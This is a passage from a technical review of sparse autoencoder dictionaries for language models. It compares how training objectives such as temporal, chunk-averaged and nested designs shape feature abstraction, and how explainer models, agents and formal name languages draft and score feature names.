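A dictionary's size and sparsity mainly affect how narrow its features are. Its reconstruction target affects their level of abstraction more directly. A standard sparse autoencoder reconstructs one token's activation vector at a time, and much of that vector represents the token itself and what is likely to come next. In a passage about plant biology, a single topic feature can help reconstruct the vector at every token, but each new word needs features of its own. Without them, the reconstruction error would rise at every position, so much of the trained dictionary represents words and formatting.

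Lexical names are therefore often correct. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, searched one layer of a public dictionary and found more than 50 features whose descriptions mention the word "the". Renaming one of these after an idea, such as "definiteness", would probably make the name worse. Bhalla and colleagues think it more likely that the training method misses much of what language models represent than that the models represent little beyond such word-level patterns.

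*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) handles the problem by moving the words out of the dictionary. It adds a lookup table to the decoder:

$$\hat{x}_t = c + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x_t)\, d_i + w_t$$

Here $w_t$ is a vector that depends only on which token is at position $t$. At the start of training, it equals the model's activation for that token without any context. The table of these vectors provides a rough reconstruction of the word, so the features can mainly represent what the context adds. The other designs change what the features have to do.

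### Making neighboring tokens agree

A text's subject usually changes slowly, while its words and grammar change at every token. In a one-sentence definition of photosynthesis, a feature for plant biology should stay active throughout, but a feature for plural nouns should fire only on words such as "plants". Bhalla and colleagues based their temporal SAE on this difference.

They reserve 20 percent of the dictionary for high-level features, which must rebuild each activation as well as they can on their own. The remaining 80 percent, the low-level features, fill in what is missing. The high-level features also have to agree between neighboring tokens, which an extra term in the loss enforces:

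$$-\log \frac{\exp\big(s(z_t,\, z_{t-1})\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(s(z_t,\, z^{(j)}_{t-1})\big)}$$

Here, $z_t$ lists the strengths of the high-level features at token $t$, and $s$ is cosine similarity. The sum covers the preceding tokens of all the pairs in the training batch, most of which come from other texts. The term is small when a token's high-level features resemble those of the token before it and differ from those in the other texts. Without the second requirement, features that never changed would minimize the term but carry no information.

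The researchers tested the method on Gemma-2-2B with about 16,000 features, using simple classifiers that took the features' strengths as input. Classifiers using the temporal SAE were better than those using standard dictionaries at identifying the subject of an exam question and which question a token came from, and about as good at identifying parts of speech. The temporal SAE's reconstructions were nearly as accurate, explaining 75 percent of the variance in the activations compared with 76 percent for a standard SAE. The usual automatic score for feature names was 0.83 for both, so it did not reflect the change in level of abstraction.

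However, meaning and grammar compete for space in the dictionary. In a variant for Pythia-160M, a small open model, Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random one from the preceding 25 or so rather than with its immediate neighbor. Accuracy at telling questions apart rose by 11 percentage points, but accuracy on parts of speech fell by 10. Enlarging the high-level part to half of the dictionary had a similar effect.

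A feature's place in the high-level part is only weak evidence that it should have a conceptual name. Information about parts of speech was spread equally over both parts. One feature, whose number places it in the high-level part, was automatically named "words related to Colorado or colon". The two words start with the same four letters but have no obvious meaning in common.

Persistence is also an imperfect sign of meaning. Capital letters or legal boilerplate can continue for pages, while a decision to abandon a plan may take only a phrase. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, note that conceptual features in ordinary dictionaries often fire at scattered positions. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) relaxes the fixed division by learning a separate coefficient for how long each feature tends to persist.

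### Encoding whole passages

Der and colleagues average the activation vectors over a whole conversation turn and train the dictionary to reconstruct that average. In a turn of 128 tokens, a topic direction present at every token keeps its full strength in the average, while the direction of a word that occurs once keeps less than 1 percent. If "the" occurs eight times, its direction keeps about 6 percent. Averaging therefore weakens the effect of wording without removing it, and weakens repeated words and formatting the least.

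In one of their examples, a chatbot says that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, when the right answer is 88. The averaged dictionary had an active feature named "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". A token-level dictionary had features for digits and numerical reasoning but apparently none for the error. The researchers picked this example for its contrast. Also, the language model that named the features received whole turns for the averaged dictionary and highlighted tokens for the token-level one, which would encourage names at different levels of abstraction.

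Wang and colleagues compared several designs under more uniform conditions. They trained every dictionary on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open model, with 65,536 features, an average of 128 active at a time, and the same billion tokens of text. They cut documents into chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and ran the model on each chunk separately, so no chunk's activations could contain information from its neighbor. If $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the average activations of two adjacent chunks, and $\hat{y}(\mu)$ is the dictionary's output for the average $\mu$, the two main losses are

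$$L_{\text{mean}} = \|\hat{y}(\mu_A) - \mu_A\|^2$$

$$L_{\text{cross}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\|\hat{y}(\mu_A) - \mu_B\|^2 + \|\hat{y}(\mu_B) - \mu_A\|^2\Big)$$

plus a term that revives unused features. The Mean-Chunk SAE rebuilds the average of its own chunk, including whatever wording survives there. The Cross-Chunk SAE predicts the average of the neighboring chunk. Two passages about the same event may share few words, so their common subject is often more useful for prediction than the wording of either. A third design, Joint-Chunk, uses half of its features to predict the neighbor and all of them to rebuild the chunk itself.

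The neighboring averages are surprisingly predictable. An ordinary network with no sparsity constraint explained about 68 percent of their variance, and the Cross-Chunk SAE came close.

These are the main comparisons with token-level dictionaries:

| Test | Chunk-level SAE | Best token-level SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Features that count as high-level | 34.8% (Mean-Chunk) | 17.2% (standard) |
| Correct partner passage among the top five | 77.0% (Cross-Chunk) | 64.1% (temporal) |
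| Backtracking detected without cue words | 66% (Mean-Chunk) | under 5% (standard and temporal) |

### What the high-level census counts

The figures in the first row come from a census of 1,000 randomly chosen features per dictionary. For each feature, a language model acting as judge read ten strongly activating texts from different documents, without knowing which dictionary the feature came from. It then assigned one of three grades:

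- 0 if no reusable rule covered at least six of the texts;
- 1 if a single surface rule explained at least eight;
- 2 if one coherent meaning or function was the best explanation for at least six.

A feature passed only if it received a grade of 2 and no surface rule was enough to explain the pattern. Surface rules included exact words, fixed phrases, punctuation, markup, local syntax and named entities.

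Under this rule, a feature fails even if it perfectly tracks direct objects or commas. The census therefore counts only conceptual features, so a dictionary that scores 34.8 percent doesn't necessarily describe the model twice as well as one that scores 17.2 percent. The features that fail aren't all lexical, and some have no common pattern at all. Some conceptual features would probably fail too. The Golden Gate Bridge feature fires on images and on text in several languages, but ten English texts about the bridge would all contain the same named entity.

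Concepts with a stereotyped wording have the same problem. In the earlier example of a feature that tracks reconsidering, 95 percent of the activating texts contain "wait". If the ten strongest texts are typical, at least eight of them will contain the word about 99 percent of the time, and the judge could reasonably fail the feature. The judge could also wrongly pass a feature that merely responds to a list of words such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm", because no single surface rule covers them all. Texts that don't activate the feature would help to expose the list, but the census doesn't use any.

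The difference between dictionaries in the census is still larger than the sampling error, which is only two or three percentage points. The temporal SAE was designed to bring out meaning, but its share was surprisingly only 16.8 percent, no better than the standard dictionary's. A set of features can evidently classify topics better without more of the individual features deserving conceptual names.

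Another of Wang and colleagues' measures is weaker evidence of the features' level of abstraction. They scored how well feature names matched new texts, but they had told the model writing the names to look for a topic, style or intent rather than a trigger word. A feature that tracked a single word was therefore unlikely to be named correctly.

### Finding passages without familiar words

The retrieval task tests whether a dictionary's features can match a passage with another from the same document. The two passages share at most 10 percent of their distinct words, and the candidates include 748 other passages of the same length. The Cross-Chunk SAE ranked the correct passage in the top five 77.0 percent of the time. In one case, both passages were about volcanic activity but shared no content words.

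Some of this advantage is expected, because the test closely resembles the Cross-Chunk SAE's training task. Passages from the same document may share a style or format as well as a subject. The result is good evidence that the features carry information across different wordings, but it doesn't show that all of this information is conceptual.

The backtracking test is more relevant to naming. Wang and colleagues had a language model write 500 passages for each of five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking, which means revising an earlier choice after an obstacle or new information. For each kind, they used 400 passages to choose the best single feature in each dictionary and kept 100 for testing. They set each feature's threshold so that at most 5 percent of ordinary documents exceeded it. New versions of the test passages either kept the reasoning without words such as "wait" or kept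 the words without the reasoning.

The temporal SAE had the best average recall on the original passages. Without the cue words, both token-level dictionaries detected less than 5 percent of the backtracking passages, while Mean-Chunk detected 66 percent. "Backtracking" would be a poor name for the chosen token-level features, even if it fits the original examples well.

The comparison is less fair to the dictionaries as a whole. The rewriting removed the words on which the token-level features had fired but did not target phrases that might matter to the Mean-Chunk feature. A stricter test would find and remove the wording that most influences each feature. Part of the difference on other versions of the passages came from how documents were scored. When Wang and colleagues averaged the standard dictionary's features over 128-token chunks and reset the thresholds, its recall on the original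 backtracking passages fell by 31 percentage points, but the share of cue-word-only passages it correctly rejected rose by 24 points.

### Keeping broad and narrow features together

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, address breadth. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 65,536 features for Gemma-2-2B that contains four smaller ones. The first 2,048 features must rebuild the activation on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on up to the full set. The loss adds up the errors at every size:

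$$L = \sum_{k} \Big\|x - c - \sum_{i=1}^{m_k} f_i(x)\, d_i\Big\|^2$$

where $m_k$ is the number of features in the $k$-th dictionary. (A further term revives unused features.)

Matryoshka SAEs counteract absorption, in which a broad feature doesn't fire on cases that a narrower feature covers. In a small model trained on children's stories, a feature for female words stopped firing on "Lily" once a larger standard dictionary had a separate feature for that name. In a Matryoshka SAE, the smallest dictionary can't use a "Lily" feature that lies outside it, so the broad feature has to keep firing. Bussmann and colleagues found separate features for "Lily" and "Sue" alongside a broad feature without such gaps, which can be named "female names" without listing exceptions.

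On the first-letter test in Gemma, with 40 active features, the nested dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard dictionary. Its reconstruction was slightly worse (70 percent of the variance instead of 72), and it took about 50 percent longer to train. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also points out that the same useful features may not return in another training run or at another sparsity, so their names may not carry over either.

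Bussmann and colleagues say the resulting features are at "different levels of abstraction", but their examples, such as punctuation marks and commas, differ in breadth rather than abstraction. The first-letter test measures how well a dictionary preserves a purely lexical property. In Bhalla and colleagues' experiments, the broad part of a Matryoshka SAE held most of the SAE's information about parts of speech, and the public dictionary with more than 50 features for "the" was also a Matryoshka SAE.

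*Tree SAE* builds a hierarchy into the dictionary. Each feature below the top layer has an assigned parent and can fire only when the parent does. The top layer must reconstruct the activation alone, and each further layer improves the reconstruction. During training, the method periodically moves child features that have stopped firing to parents with more error left to explain.

*Tree SAE* shows that counting shared texts can identify the wrong parent for a feature. One feature fires mainly on expressions of time such as "today" and "morning". Another fires on "Republican" and "Democrat", and the time feature is weakly active whenever this political feature fires. By counting alone, the time feature looks like a perfect parent, though the two are unrelated. *Tree SAE* therefore also requires the parent's direction to help reconstruct the child's concept. To check this, it trains a classifier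 to detect the child's activations and compares both features' directions with the classifier's direction.

Comparing directions alone can also mislead. The direction of a feature that fires on "Monday" was close to that of a time feature, which is related by meaning, but closer still to that of a feature for the strings "Mon" and "Poly", which is related by spelling. Only the pattern of firing shows which of the two covers the cases where the "Monday" feature fires.

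In tests on GPT-2 Small with about 24,000 features, Tree SAEs performed about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, and more of their parent-child pairs met both conditions. Some pairs still failed, and the rigid structure left many features unused.

### What averaging throws away

A larger share of conceptual features is an improvement only if the lost lexical features were unimportant to the model, which is doubtful. To predict the next token, a language model must track open brackets and encode that "19" usually follows "COVID-". A dictionary trained on averages of several hundred tokens is unlikely to represent either.

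Der and colleagues' results show how much detail averaging loses. When a language model had to match a list of feature names to one of ten texts, it succeeded 95.0 percent of the time with token-level features and 73.9 percent with averaged ones. The averaged features were better at covering a structured summary of the text, winning 87.9 percent of comparisons with other feature lists. But the summary had entries for tone, audience, intent and the like, and the model that wrote it was told not to quote the text, so this test favored conceptual names, much as the census did. In one prompt format, the judge also showed no preference for averaged features.

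The averaged dictionary reconstructed individual tokens very poorly. Its error was 1.80 times the average squared length of the activations, which is worse than predicting zero everywhere, while a token-level dictionary's error was 0.16 times that average. This is partly because the averaged dictionary was tested on inputs unlike those it was trained on, since the token-level dictionary also did badly on averages.

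Stronger evidence comes from attribution graphs, which estimate how features in one layer affect features in later layers and the model's output. Der and colleagues measured how much of this influence passed through named features and how much through the part of the activations that the dictionary failed to rebuild. On 300 conversations, the averaged dictionary accounted for less of this influence than the token-level one, so the model apparently uses some of the detail that averaging removes.

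A nested dictionary accounted for the most. Half of its features learn to rebuild the average of a turn, and the full set rebuilds each token. Its error on individual tokens was almost as low as the token-level dictionary's (0.167 against 0.162). Its features won only 31.5 percent of the comparisons of how well features covered the summaries, but it provides both turn-level and token-level features.

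Averaged features can still be more useful for a particular question. Der and colleagues traced a 14-turn conversation in which a model went from refusing a request to producing repetitive nonsense. With averaged features, the trace led back through a feature for attempts to override safety rules, whereas with token-level features it led to "chemical compound names" and "JSON". This was a single conversation with a graph assembled by hand, so it shows what averaged features can reveal but not how often they do.

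How abstract a dictionary's features typically are depends heavily on its training objective. Wang and colleagues got twice the share of conceptual features from the same layer of the same model with a different objective, so neither share measures the model's own balance between words and ideas. The objective also changes what counts as evidence for a name. A feature computed from an averaged passage doesn't fire at a single token, so a researcher who suspects that it tracks a word has to compare whole passages with and without that word.

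## Collecting examples and drafting candidate names

Dictionaries have too many features for people to name by hand, so researchers usually have a language model, called the explainer, write the names. The explainer works from a few dozen excerpts on which the feature fires. Researchers first choose the texts, cut them to length and mark the important words, and these choices affect whether the same feature gets a lexical, syntactic or conceptual name.

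### The standard procedure

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, introduced a widely used pipeline called Delphi. It has four steps:

1. Run the model and its dictionary on a corpus and record where each feature fires. The researchers used 10 million tokens of web text, split into pieces of 256 tokens.
2. Select examples for each feature. The explainer receives 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each.
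3. Put double angle brackets around the tokens on which the feature fires, and list their strengths after the excerpt.
4. Ask the explainer (here Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta) for one short description of the pattern.

Naming a million features this way costs about $200.

Splitting the corpus into short pieces excludes some features. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, 15 percent never fired on 256-token pieces, compared with 5 percent on 1,024-token pieces. A feature for a single word can fire without much preceding text, so the features missed for lack of context are probably more often conceptual.

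The 32-token excerpts favor lexical and syntactic names for the same reason. They hold roughly two dozen words, enough to show a word and its grammar but often not why the writer said "wait". Paulo and colleagues tried other lengths on more than 500 features and found little change in the scores, which measure how well another language model can use a name to recognize activating texts. But they expect the pipeline to do badly on features that are active over longer stretches of text, and a small group of these could easily have little effect on the average score.

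Marking the firing tokens draws attention to individual words. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compared two common formats. The first gives the explainer five excerpts as lists of tokens, each token with a strength from 0 to 10, and has it complete a sentence about the main thing the neuron finds. The second provides 20 excerpts as ordinary text with the firing tokens marked. A list makes it harder to follow what the passage is about, so it probably favors lexical names more than marked text does. Marked text produced more accurate names, but it also came with four times as many examples.

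The instructions in Delphi, by contrast, encourage broader names. Paulo and colleagues tell the explainer not to focus on examples of important tokens and to "summarize the patterns found in the examples". In one of their sample answers, the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the name is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". An explainer that imitates this answer will look for a category even when the examples contain only one word. Wang and colleagues' instructions went further by asking for a topic, style or intent.

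### Strong examples and typical ones

Researchers often show the explainer only a feature's strongest activations, because their common pattern is easiest to see. But the strongest activations can be unrepresentative. Parkhamchuk and Payne, who studied Gemma features in the SPAR research program in late 2025, report that weaker activations make up more than 98 percent of the total and look much noisier.

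Paulo and colleagues compared names drafted from the examples with the strongest activations with names drafted from examples sampled across all activation strengths. The latter usually scored better because they also covered the weaker activations. In two of the published cases, the choice of examples changed the name's level of abstraction as well as its breadth.

One feature's strongest examples led to a name about buffers, things that separate or protect one thing from another. The wider sample also contained "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", from the television series. The explainer added these to the name, and its score rose from 0.74 to 0.93 on detection, which tests whole passages, and from 0.80 to 0.95 on fuzzing, which tests marked tokens. But the new name awkwardly joins three unrelated meanings: spatial separation, enthusiasts and a television character. Neither name includes the obvious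 alternative, that the feature responds to words beginning with "buff".

The wider sample made the name worse in the other case. When shown the strongest examples, the explainer wrote that the feature fires on descriptions of food, often leftovers, and this name scored 0.89 on both detection and fuzzing. When shown the wider sample, it wrote that the tokens often come before or after prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. That name scored 0.54 on detection and 0.57 on fuzzing, barely better than guessing. Almost every English word is near a preposition or an article, so the explainer had probably failed to find a pattern, even though the name sounds syntactic.

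In both cases, the strongest examples led to a conceptual name. Two hand-picked cases can't show how common this is, but drafting a name from each kind of sample takes little work. If the two names are at different levels of abstraction, it is worth looking more closely at the weaker examples before choosing between them.

### What a single corpus can hide

The corpus limits which patterns an explainer can find. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known demonstration. It predates sparse autoencoders for language models and examines individual neurons in BERT, a Google language model from 2018. The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer followed a different pattern in each corpus. Among questions from the website Quora, they were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described dated events,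 such as an air battle on September 15, 1940. In novels, they described characters taking documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of briefcases and pockets.

The right level of abstraction for the name is uncertain even within one corpus. The Quora sentences are all questions about a song, and nearly all use the wording "What is the meaning behind the song". The Wikipedia sentences are about history and begin with a date. Each set would support either a conceptual or a syntactic name, but none of these names would fit the novels.

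To see how common this was, the researchers examined sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were random. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets that strongly activated a neuron, compared with 14 percent of the random sets. Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across four corpora. Patterns were about as common for randomly chosen directions in BERT's activation space, appearing in 82 percent of sets. A clear pattern among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction means anything in particular.

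Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ten furthest along any direction will often resemble each other. The four corpora also occupy different regions, so each has a different group of similar sentences furthest along the same direction.

Sparse autoencoder features are chosen more carefully than neurons or random directions, and researchers now use much broader corpora. Paulo and colleagues got similar median detection scores on two of these corpora, 0.74 and 0.76, but both are large mixtures of many kinds of text. Names based on a specialized collection, such as transcripts of models solving mathematics problems, may still not fit what the features respond to in other text.

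### Token-distribution entropy

Before drafting any names, a researcher can check whether a feature's activity is concentrated on a few tokens or spread over many. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, measure this with the entropy of the token distribution. They add up the feature's strength on each token of the vocabulary across its strongest examples. If $A_v$ is the total for token $v$, its share is

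$$p_v = \frac{A_v}{\sum_u A_u}$$

and the entropy, in bits, is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v .$$

If a feature fires on only one token, that token's share is 1, so $H = -1 \times \log_2 1 = 0$. If its activity is spread evenly over eight tokens, each share is 1/8, so $H = -8 \times \tfrac{1}{8} \times \log_2 \tfrac{1}{8} = 3$ bits. In general, $2^H$ is the number of equally active tokens that would give the same entropy.

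Heap and colleagues found that entropy rises from layer to layer in trained models, though not in ones with random weights. This fits the expectation that later layers have more abstract features. They also caution that entropy doesn't measure abstractness directly, and some simple examples show why:

- Suppose 95 percent of a feature's activity is on "wait" and 1 percent is on each of five other words. The entropy is only 0.40 bits, but the feature may still track the concept of reconsidering a plan.
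- A feature for words starting with S might spread its activity evenly over a thousand tokens. Its entropy would be about 10 bits, although the property is purely lexical.
- A tokenizer may treat "wait" and "Wait", each with and without a space in front, as four different tokens. A feature that fires equally on all four has an entropy of 2 bits, although it responds to one word.

Entropy also doesn't measure the context around the firing token, so a feature for "the" in mathematical text has the same near-zero entropy as a feature for "the" in any text. Low entropy is a good reason to draft a lexical name, and high entropy mostly rules out names that cite a single word.

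Parkhamchuk and Payne use a simpler measure, the share of a feature's activity that falls on its most common token. It is 1 for the feature with one token and 0.125 for the feature with eight. When this share was at least 0.5, the best of three naming methods averaged a score of 91.6 percent. When it was below 0.1, the best averaged 76.7 percent. Features that respond to many tokens are evidently harder to name by any method, though each group had only five features.

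### Semantic regexes

When a feature's name is free text, its level of abstraction can be hard to tell. Boggust and colleagues give the example of two features in different layers of Gemma that both fire on the token "Advertisement". An explainer labeled one "the word Advertisement" and the other "advertisement markers", which could easily be mistaken for the name of a concept.

Their alternative is a small formal language in which the explainer has to state the kind of pattern it means. It is modeled on regular expressions, which programmers use to search for patterns in text. The researchers developed it by looking through thousands of features on Neuronpedia, a public website that shows features with their examples and automatic names, and adding components until the language could describe every feature they examined. These are the main ones:

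| Component | Example | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `[:symbol color:]` | the exact string "color" |
| Lexeme | `[:lexeme color:]` | forms of the word, such as "colors" and "coloring" |
| Field | `[:field color:]` | words for colors, such as "red" and "blue" |
| Context | `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` | "a blue state" but not "blue skies" |

Components can follow one another, as in `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` for a time followed by "p.m." They can also be alternatives or optional.

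Symbols and lexemes give lexical names, and fields give conceptual ones. A context adds a condition to either, so "'the' in mathematical text" is a symbol inside a context. The syntactic level has no component of its own. Sequences can describe fixed constructions, but an explainer would have to stretch the meaning of a field to express "direct object". Fields suit concepts expressed in single words or phrases. A passage can describe a change of plan without using any particular phrase for it, so a name for a feature that responds to changes of plan would have to rely mostly on the context component.

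To compare the formats, Boggust and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini name and score 100 features per layer in one GPT-2 dictionary and two Gemma dictionaries. The lengths below cover all three, and the other figures are for GPT-2:

| | Semantic regex | Free text from marked excerpts | Free text from token lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in characters | 41 | 139 | 55 |
| Identical names from new samples | 33.6% | 0% | 12.2% |
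| Detection | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Fuzzing | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Clarity | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

Clarity measures whether texts written to fit the name activate the feature more than random texts do. On clarity, semantic regexes were within a 5 percent margin of the better free-text method in all three dictionaries, which supports the researchers' conclusion that semantic regexes are on a par with free text. On detection and fuzzing, however, the regexes averaged lower than the better free-text method in every dictionary. Using the regex language seems to reduce accuracy somewhat, at least when the explainer has learned it from a short description and a few examples.

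The second row of the table comes from naming the same feature five times, each time from a different random sample of its examples. Free text is at a disadvantage because two paraphrases count as different names, but identical names are useful because they make it easy to find features that do the same thing. Even with regexes, two-thirds of the repeated drafts differed, so a single draft is not very stable in any format.

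The components correspond roughly to levels of abstraction, so a program can count them across a whole model. With 1,000 features per layer, names in later layers had more components, and fields became more common while lexemes became less common. Because the counts describe names, they partly reflect the explainer's habits. For example, an explainer that can't find a precise pattern may name a broad field instead. Token-distribution entropy also rose, which makes the trend more convincing because entropy doesn't depend on an explainer.

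Boggust and colleagues also tested whether people understand the names. They recruited 24 AI experts and chose 12 GPT-2 features for which both formats were accurate. For each name, a participant wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss, a similar phrase that should not. The researchers compared how strongly the feature activated on the best of the three phrases and on the near miss. Participants did as well or better with semantic regexes on 9 of the 12 features.

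Some free-text names misled participants by adding a concept to a lexical pattern. One feature fires on variants of "expected to", but its free-text name also included the idea of anticipation or prediction. One participant therefore offered a sentence about not knowing what "expected to" means as a near miss, but it activated the feature strongly. The regex, `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]`, contains only the lexical pattern, so it doesn't encourage this mistake.

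Short names could also mislead by leaving out a condition that matters, even when they were at the right level of abstraction. One feature fires on days of the week within full sentences, but its regex was just `[:field days of the week:]`. Many participants wrote only "Monday", which barely activated it. The free-text name mentioned specific events, and participants who read it wrote longer phrases that activated the feature more strongly. Similarly, a feature for famous musicians such as Taylor Swift was named `[:field musician:]`, which wrongly suggests that it also fires strongly on "guitarist".

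### Explainers that read the feature's direction

Other researchers have trained explainers that need no examples when they name a feature. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, add the feature's direction to the activations of a language model while it reads a fixed request for an explanation:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\hat{v}$$

Here $h$ is the activation at a token of the request, $\hat{v}$ is the feature's direction scaled to length one, $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the activations there, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The researchers then train the model's later layers to respond with the feature's name. Their best version used Gemma 3 27B and 48,000 quality-filtered names from Neuronpedia.

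On new features that met the training standard, the trained model's names agreed with Neuronpedia's 52.3 percent of the time, or 56.1 percent with a stricter standard for the Neuronpedia names. Agreement reached 80.5 percent on low-numbered features, which in this nested dictionary must reconstruct activations without the higher-numbered ones. The same model without training agreed at most 2.5 percent of the time.

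In some published cases, the two methods chose different levels:

| Neuronpedia | Trained explainer | Where the feature fires most strongly |
|---|---|---|
| lasting, enduring, eternal states | forever | always "forever" |
| Gu followed by letters or syllables | gu- prefix | "guarana", "gucci", "guillaume" |
| energetic social activities and atmospheres | lively atmosphere | always "lively", including in debates and music |

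The trained explainer's lexical name for the first feature fits the evidence better, but its name for the last feature is still conceptual, although the evidence supports "the word 'lively'" equally well. "Prefix" is also questionable, since the "gu" in "gucci" isn't a meaningful part of the word.

Reading the direction avoids choosing a corpus and excerpts for each new feature, but the explainer learned from names that came from such excerpts, so it may have learned their usual level of abstraction too. Agreement with Neuronpedia can't reveal a mistake that both methods make. The explainer also worked less well in later layers, where conceptual features should be more common. With 12,000 training names, agreement on the first test fell from 48.1 percent at layer 16 to 24.5 percent at layer 53.

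A direction also doesn't fully determine when a feature fires. An explainer given only directions would probably give the same name to both of Peng and colleagues' "starts with a" features, although the one in the smaller dictionary fails to fire on many words that start with "a".

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the target model's activations to correct its explainer. After similar training on Neuronpedia names, the explainer proposes several names for each feature. Another language model writes texts to fit each name, and the name's score is the feature's highest activation on those texts. The explainer then learns to prefer the highest-scoring name over a plausible one with a lower score. After two rounds, texts written from its names activated features in Gemma-2-9B more reliably than texts written from GPT-5's or Claude's names. In one layer, the trained explainer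 scored 46 percent and the other two about 40 percent. In another, the scores were 55 and 49 percent.

This reward favors names full of specific triggers. For one feature, Neuronpedia's name was about coding syntax and web development, and a text written from it didn't activate the feature. The trained explainer's name listed the programming language Dart, one of its libraries, a particular file and the terms "Zone", "async" and "Future". A text that included all of these reached an activation of 135.5, well above the feature's highest recorded strength (80.6). The longer name is clearly better for activating the feature, but it doesn't show which triggers matter. The score depends only on the best text, so adding a term that has no effect doesn't lower it.

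### Agents that test their own drafts

A person who studies a feature on Neuronpedia usually guesses a name, types in a few sentences to test it and revises the guess. Agent-based explainers automate this. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts from ten examples that activate the feature strongly and has GPT-5 write four candidate names. For each candidate, the agent writes a test text, measures how strongly the feature activates on it and decides whether to accept, revise or reject the name. It can accept several candidates if the feature responds to several patterns.

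Testing often made the names more lexical:

- Neuronpedia named one feature after negative contractions with "n't", which is a syntactic name. Because "won't" and "don't" produced no activation, the agent narrowed it to "can't".
- A feature named after land habitats, animals and planets turned out to respond to the token "terrestrial" and to the fragment "restrial".
- A feature for Java exceptions, especially those about invalid arguments, responded mainly to the string "IllegalArgument".

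In another case, tests supported naming a feature after a concept rather than a word. The feature fired on "RLock" in Python, "mutex" in C++ and "synchronized" in Java, which are all ways to keep parallel processes from interfering with each other. It did not fire on a sentence about turning the lock on a door. The name "the word 'lock'" would be too narrow, because it leaves out "mutex" and "synchronized", and too broad, because it includes door locks.

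Agents also have built-in preferences. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built one that can look for triggers without a corpus, by placing every token of the vocabulary in a very short template such as "The" followed by the token. For a single feature, this needs 87 percent less text than a corpus search. After revisions, the resulting names scored 88.5 percent, compared with 91.4 percent when the agent started from Neuronpedia's examples. But a lone word after "The" can hardly express a change of plan, so this method makes lexical candidates much easier to find. The agent's rules also recommend narrowing a name to the observed token pattern if texts that fit it fail to activate the feature. This would have been right for "terrestrial" and wrong for a concept whose examples were merely badly written. (The agent can also change the template, and it writes a separate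 name for the feature's effect on the model's output.)

The evidence that agents write better names varies with the test. Han and colleagues compared an agent's names with names the same explainer wrote in one pass, using layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model. The agent's names scored 0.67 and the one-pass names 0.12 on how reliably texts written from them activated the feature. The scores for predicting the feature's activity on other texts were closer, at 0.68 and 0.52, and in one layer of another model there was no difference. The agent revises its names by writing texts and checking whether they activate the feature, so its names gained more on the test that most resembles this procedure. Liu and colleagues report that their agent outscored Han and colleagues' agent, 91.4 to 78.3 percent, but they also used a measure that their agent uses to revise its names.

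Parkhamchuk and Payne read Delphi's names for 50 Gemma features and judged that 19 failed. Seven didn't describe the feature's activations well, seven didn't reflect that the feature was mainly about the model's output, three were unclear or wordy, and two were wrong, including "short substrings" for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u". They then gave an agent tools to fix these problems and found no overall gain, though the agent did correct some names. For example, it replaced a lexical name that attributed activations to the preposition "on" with a conceptual one, because the feature responds to nouns about television.

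They also had human interpretability experts name features, with full use of Neuronpedia and the ability to test sentences and steer the model. On 27 features, these were the average scores:

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Delphi | 83.8% |
| Agent | 81.6% |
| Human experts | 67.6% |

The experts' names may have scored badly because they were more detailed. One expert wrote that a feature fires on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". Delphi's name for the feature was just "The phrase 'so far'". The expert's name scored 59 percent on detection and Delphi's scored 97.5 percent, although the expert's covers more of the feature's activity. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the scoring model handles such qualifications poorly. The sample is small, but the example is a good reason not to discard a detailed name just because a simpler one scores higher.

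*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) reverses the task by giving an agent the description of a concept and asking it to find the matching feature. The agent writes up to 64 texts at a time and sees which features respond. This helps when a developer wants a feature for a specific concept, such as deception. But the description fixes the name's level of abstraction before anyone looks at the feature, so the agent has to include texts that express the concept without its usual words. Otherwise, it may return a feature that responds to those words rather than the concept.

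### Describing a single input

Some newer tools describe the activations at one point in one text instead of giving features permanent names. Meng and colleagues list several projects that train language models to do this. Activation Oracles, for example, answer questions about activations in ordinary language. A researcher can ask which word the model is processing or what it predicts the writer will do next, so the question largely determines how abstract the answer is.

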